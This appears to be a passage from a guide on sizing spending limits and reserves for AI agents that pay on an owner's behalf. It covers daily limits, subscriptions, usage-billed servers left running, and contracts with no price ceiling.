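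The same reasoning helps set the daily limit. For example, a $20,000 limit might interrupt genuine work twice a year, at a cost of $600 each time, while a $30,000 limit would avoid both interruptions. The higher limit would save $1,200 a year but add up to $10,000 to the loss from a runaway fault. If a fault would spend the full extra $10,000, raising the limit is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below 12 per cent a year. An owner who can't bear a $30,000 loss should keep the lower limit regardless.

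### Commitments without a fixed price

A limit on payments can miss most of what an agent has committed its owner to pay. A two-year software subscription at $200 a month costs $200 at signing but commits the owner to $4,800, so all of it should count towards the limit. If the owner can cancel after three months without a penalty, only $600 needs to count.

For services with usage-based prices, the commitment depends on how long the service can run. Suppose an agent rents 20 servers at $50 an hour each and forgets to turn them off on Friday evening. If someone notices 60 hours later, the bill is $60,000, although the agent made no payment all weekend. The owner can reserve an amount in advance:

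amount to reserve = hourly price × hours until someone can stop the service

The cost would stay within $20,000 if the servers shut down automatically after 20 hours, or if the agent could rent only six of them for the weekend. A spending cap at the supplier would also work if it turns the servers off. If the cap only sends an email, or relies on usage figures that arrive six hours late, the owner should add the delay to the hours in the formula.

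The amount owed under other contracts depends on a future price or on how much work turns out to be necessary. The onion contract that the shop agents nearly signed would have made the shop pay the difference if the price rose above $0.65 a pound. With an agreed ceiling of $3 a pound, the most it could owe on 400 pounds would be $940, and the agent could reserve that. Without a ceiling, no amount is safe to reserve, so the system should reject the contract unless a person negotiates a maximum or knowingly accepts the open-ended risk.
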